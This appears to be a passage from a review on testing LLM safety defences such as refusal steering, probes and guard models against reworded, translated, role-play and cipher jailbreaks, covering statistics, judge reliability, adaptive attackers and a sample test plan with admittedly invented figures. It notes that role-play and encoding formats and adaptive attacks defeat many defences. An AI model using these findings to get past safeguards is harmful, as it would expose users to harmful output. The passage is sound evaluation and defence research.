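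The test should also give the same altered requests to the model without the intervention. Without this baseline, which Le and Le's steering study lacked, a developer can't tell whether the changes weakened the intervention or made the model itself more likely to comply. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, wrappers alone made Llama answer 23 harmful requests that it had refused in plain form. A report should give both the final failure rate, which matters to users, and how much the intervention reduced it.

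The developer should fix the threshold, layer and steering strength before seeing any results on the altered inputs. Nguyen and colleagues report results for several steering strengths on the same 250 prompts. This is useful for studying how steering works, but the best result is an optimistic estimate of what a developer would get by choosing the strength in advance. Setting a new threshold for each language or format also gives an optimistic estimate. A deployed system can do this only if it can recognise the language or format, so the result with one fixed threshold should come first.

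Demirkiran and Ernstberger registered their main hypothesis before testing any guard on reworded requests, and they identify the languages and guards they added later. This makes it harder to present a chance finding as a planned one. A test with many formats also needs a correction for multiple comparisons. With 20 formats and a 5% significance level, chance alone would produce one apparent failure on average. The library *evalci* (2026) applies such corrections to all comparisons, not just those a user chooses to report.

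### Judging the answers as well as the detector

The test should run the protected model and evaluate its answers, because a detector can flag many attacks and still prevent little harm. The filter in Luo and colleagues' study mostly blocked attacks the model would have refused anyway. Evaluating answers also identifies requests that evade a filter but are so heavily encoded that the model can't decode them.

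An adequate test must report over-refusal separately for each format. Suppose a system refuses 2% of harmless English requests and 30% of harmless Swahili ones. If 95% of the harmless requests in the test are in English and the rest are in Swahili, the overall rate is 3.4%, which looks acceptable although the system is close to unusable in Swahili.

Answer quality should be tested the same way, because steering can turn answers into gibberish, which is harmless but useless. The method for detecting refusals also has to suit the format. Nguyen and colleagues searched for stock phrases to measure refusals of harmless requests. An English phrase list would miss a refusal in French, and could miss one written in character during a role-play.

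### How much evidence a test contains

An average failure rate doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by trying other forms of the same request. If each form has an independent 2% chance of defeating an intervention, the chance that at least one of 50 forms defeats it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the intervention instead fails on the same 2% of requests in every form, the chance stays at 2%.

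A fair comparison of two attacks, or of a model with and without a defence, gives both sides the same number of attempts, because repetition alone can greatly raise the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unchanged prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with the randomness of its answers set high, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. An earlier study, which used a different judge, reported 88% for the best jailbreak with about 50 attempts, but 31% for the plain prompts with only one attempt.

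Different forms of one request also provide less evidence than the same number of separate requests. With m forms per request and a correlation ρ between the results for the same request,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If a test uses 200 requests in ten forms each, and results for the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 2,000 results then carry about as much information as 364 independent ones. At a 10% failure rate, the 95% margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points for 2,000 independent results.

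| Requests | Forms of each | Results | Equivalent independent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 364 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 392 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 1,333 |

Adding requests therefore improves an estimate of the average much more than adding forms of the same requests, but finding the worst case requires many forms. To account for the correlation between forms of the same request, researchers usually resample whole requests, with all their forms, when computing confidence intervals.

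Real tests can have even larger design effects. Luo and colleagues made 23 comparisons across models and attacks, all using the same 200 requests. The design effect was 9.3, so the 23 comparisons gave about as much information as 2.5 independent ones. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge a similar weakness in their study. They resampled 589 agent runs even though these came from only 58 user requests, so their intervals are probably too narrow.

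If a test finds no failures in n independent trials, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, by the arithmetic that Gao applied to calibration sets. Treating all 2,000 results as independent gives a bound of 0.15%, and adjusting for the design effect raises it to about 0.8%. But the correlation between failures can't be estimated from a test that has none, so it is safer to count requests instead of results. If none of the 200 requests fails in any of its ten forms, the bound on the share of requests with at least one failure is 3/200, or 1.5%.

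Researchers who find no change should also state how large a change their test could have missed. Kaplan calculates the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error. With 30 questions in six paraphrases each, this was about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and the behaviour. With 35 harmful requests in one wording each, it was 11 to 23 points. Many safety tests of this size would probably miss a ten-point increase in harmful answers.

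### When the judge depends on its own instructions

Most studies use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that judge can also be sensitive to wording. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one answer from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged all the answers under 12 sets of instructions that shared the same definition of harm. The instructions asked it either to examine each claim separately or to judge the answer as a whole, with or without an expert persona. Zhang wrote each of these four combinations in three versions that differed only in wording.

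The share of the same DeepSeek V3 answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the judging instructions. Even among instructions that differed only in wording, the range reached 20.1 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the range across all the instructions was 2.1 points. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but models in between often changed places.

Most of the instability came from copyright, where the harm rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Averaged over the six models, the overall harm rate ranged from about 6% to 18%. Copyright made up a quarter of the test and could account for as many as ten of those 12 points. People disagree about when a paraphrase of a protected text becomes harmful. The harm rate in a test on weapons or cybercrime may vary much less. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show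 which instructions gave the most accurate results.

Wording seems to matter far less in Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026). On 141 answers from AILuminate, another safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of its instructions for less than 0.5%. But another 12.4% came from wordings that affected different judges differently. The two results are compatible, because Zhang's main experiment used a single judge and so could not separate a general effect of wording from one specific to that judge. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) likewise found that the effect of a judge's prompt format depends on the pairing of judge and model.

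Judges can also fail to adapt to a new safety policy. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) changed the policy in the instructions of 13 judges. A policy might, for example, classify requests about alcohol as unsafe. The judges mostly kept applying the idea of safety they had learned in training. They made better use of factual information, as explanations of recent slang and events raised their average F1 score by 0.06 and irrelevant explanations did no noticeable harm. A short glossary may therefore help a judge with slang rewordings, but a developer with an unusual safety policy can't assume that a judge will apply it.

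A judge whose accuracy depends on format can create the appearance of a robustness failure. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for a true harm rate t:

measured rate = recall × t + false positive rate × (1 − t)

Suppose 10% of answers are truly harmful for both plain and role-play requests, and the judge catches 90% of them in either format. If its false positive rate is 2% on plain answers and 15% on role-play answers, the measured harm rates are 10.8% and 22.5%, so harm appears to double when it hasn't changed. This is a realistic concern. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels and found that a judge's good results on standard data may not carry over to answers produced under attack.

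Luo and colleagues found two such problems in their own judges. A substitute for one benchmark's grader marked about 30% of word-for-word refusals as successful attacks, and they excluded it from their conclusions. Two other judges disagreed about an attack that tries many variations of a prompt, with Llama Guard 3 marking it successful on 94% of requests and Qwen3-14B on 26%. Llama Guard had also guided several of the attack searches, and such a search can end up finding the judge's mistakes.

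A developer can reduce these errors in several ways.

- Use several judges and several wordings of their instructions, and report the range. Messing estimates that three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would reduce it only a little further at 120 times the cost.
- Have people label a sample of answers from every format, with and without the defence, and report the judge's recall and false positive rate for each. With these rates, the formula above can be solved for the true harm rate.
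- Give the judge some known refusals and some clearly harmful answers before relying on it.
- Publish the exact instructions, and don't use the final judge to guide an attack.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In an adaptive evaluation, the attackers know how the defence works and change their approach when an attempt fails. The results can differ greatly from those on a fixed set of jailbreaks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences, most of them with attack success rates above 90%, although the original evaluations of most had found rates near zero.

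Nobody can test every possible attack, so a claim of resistance needs to state the attackers' budget. This includes the number of attempts, the time and computing power available, and whether the attackers can see the model's weights, its scores or only its final replies. A defence that raises the typical number of attempts needed from five to 500 may be worth having even if every request eventually gets through. To show that increase, the attackers have to attack the undefended model with the same budget.

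Testers should have at least as many resources as the people the defence is meant to stop. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) gives its testers access and information at least as good as novice misusers would have, and lets them choose the easiest harmful requests from a list. If even these testers need a lot of effort, real misusers should need at least as much. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests telling testers exactly how the defence works or loosening its thresholds, since real attackers may put in much more effort than testers do. It also recommends keeping the testers separate from the defence's developers so that they don't share blind spots.

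Results from adaptive attacks are weak evidence of how an intervention performs for ordinary users, because the attackers deliberately look for unusual failures. The results also become outdated as attackers learn, which is why the AI Security Institute asks developers to plan regular reassessments.

### What the existing test sets cover

Four public test sets cover many of the changes that matter, but each has large gaps.

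| Test set | First released | Forms covered | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 2024 | 20 variations, including slang, misspellings, role-play, persuasion, ciphers and five languages other than English | No harmless requests |
| StrongREJECT | 2024 | Seven classes in Nguyen and colleagues' version: one plain, four framed and two encoded | No harmless requests or ordinary rewordings |
| WildJailbreak | 2024 | Harmful and harmless requests in disguises based on real users' jailbreaks | Does not put each request through the same set of changes |
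| XSTest | 2023 | Plain requests, many of them harmless but alarming | No changes of format or language |

SORRY-Bench is the best starting point for studying one change of form at a time. Its answers come with human safety labels, which Alloula and colleagues used to test judges. Its largest gap is the lack of harmless requests written in the same 20 variations, which a developer could create from the harmless requests in XSTest. WildJailbreak already has disguised harmless requests, but comparing them with a separate set of plain requests mixes the effect of the disguise with differences in subject.

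None of the four benchmarks covers long dialogues, agent logs or tool results in JSON. They are also two to three years old, and developers may have trained on them. WildJailbreak's creators released it partly as training data. A good score may therefore reflect familiarity with the test, so the final test should include new requests that the developer keeps private. LinguaGuardBench, which Demirkiran and Ernstberger released, covers reworded and translated requests to agents but has only 58 original requests.

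### How the main studies compare

The next table scores six studies of different interventions. A dash means that the requirement doesn't fit the study's design.

| Requirement | Le and Le (steering) | Goyal and Daumé (steering) | Nguyen and colleagues (steering) | Luo and colleagues (probe) | Pinneri and Louizos (guards) | Demirkiran and Ernstberger (guards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning checked | Partly | – | – | Partly | Partly | Yes |
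| Harmful and harmless inputs altered alike | – | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Placebo or repeated runs | – | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Undefended model on the same inputs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Settings fixed beforehand | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whole families of changes held out | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Model's answers judged | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
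| Over-refusal or false alarms by format | – | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Search aimed at the defence | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

Goyal and Daumé, like Nguyen and colleagues, judged real answers but did not test harmless requests in the same disguises. Their results show how much harm steering allows or prevents in a new format, but not how much normal use it would block there. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's measurements of guard verdicts are the most careful, but no agent carried out the actions, so the study can't show how much harm the changed verdicts would cause.

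### A test plan for a steering defence

Suppose a developer has used plain English requests to build a gated refusal vector for an open chat model with eight billion parameters. The developer could test all three claims as follows.

1. Write down the limits in advance. For ordinary rewordings, the share of harmful requests answered may rise by at most five percentage points over the original wording, and so may the share of harmless requests refused. The same limits apply to each unseen format.
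2. Collect 600 harmful and 600 harmless requests on similar subjects, none of them used to build the vector.
3. Prepare ten forms of each: the original, a whitespace placebo, a rewording by a person, a rewording by a language model, typos, a translation, a role-play frame, neutral text of the same length as that frame, a cipher, and the request placed at the third turn of a dialogue. Check the meaning, with fluent speakers reading the translations.
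4. Tune the vector and its gate on other requests, using only plain, reworded and misspelt forms. Then fix the layer, strength, gate threshold and judges' instructions.
5. Run every form twice with steering and twice without it, which gives 48,000 answers. Record whether the gate opened, so that a missed request can be told apart from a vector that failed.
6. Have people label 50 answers from each form with steering and 50 without, 1,000 in all, and use these labels to check the judges.
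7. Give a separate team full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. Have them spend the same budget on the unsteered model.

The five-point limit determines the number of requests. With 600 requests, if the outcome differs between two forms for 20% of them, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.2/600), or 1.8 points. The smallest detectable change is 2.8 times that, or about five points. Detecting a change half as large would take four times as many requests.

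The results might look like this, in percent. The numbers are invented.

| Form | Harmful answered, unsteered | Harmful answered, steered | Harmless refused, unsteered | Harmless refused, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Rewording by a person | 14 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Neutral text added | 13 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Role-play frame | 45 | 28 | 5 | 31 |

With steering, harmful answers rise by one percentage point when requests are reworded. If the outcome differs between the two forms for 5% of requests, the 90% interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.5 points, which is within the limit. The rise in needless refusals is equally small. If the typos and the other rewordings give similar results, the developer can claim stability under ordinary variation.

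The role-play results rule out the same claim for unseen formats. Steering reduces harmful answers by 17 points in role-play, compared with nine on plain requests, so the vector still works. But the model still answers 28% of harmful requests and now refuses 31% of harmless ones. The neutral text causes neither problem, so the length of the frame doesn't explain them. Raising the steering strength would probably increase the needless refusals. The gate records would show whether the remaining harmful answers come from requests the gate missed.

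If the separate team defeats none of its 100 requests, the upper bound on the share that a team of that skill could defeat with 200 attempts per request is about 3%. If it defeats 60 with steering and 90 without, the developer can say that steering makes attacks harder within that budget, but not that it stops them.
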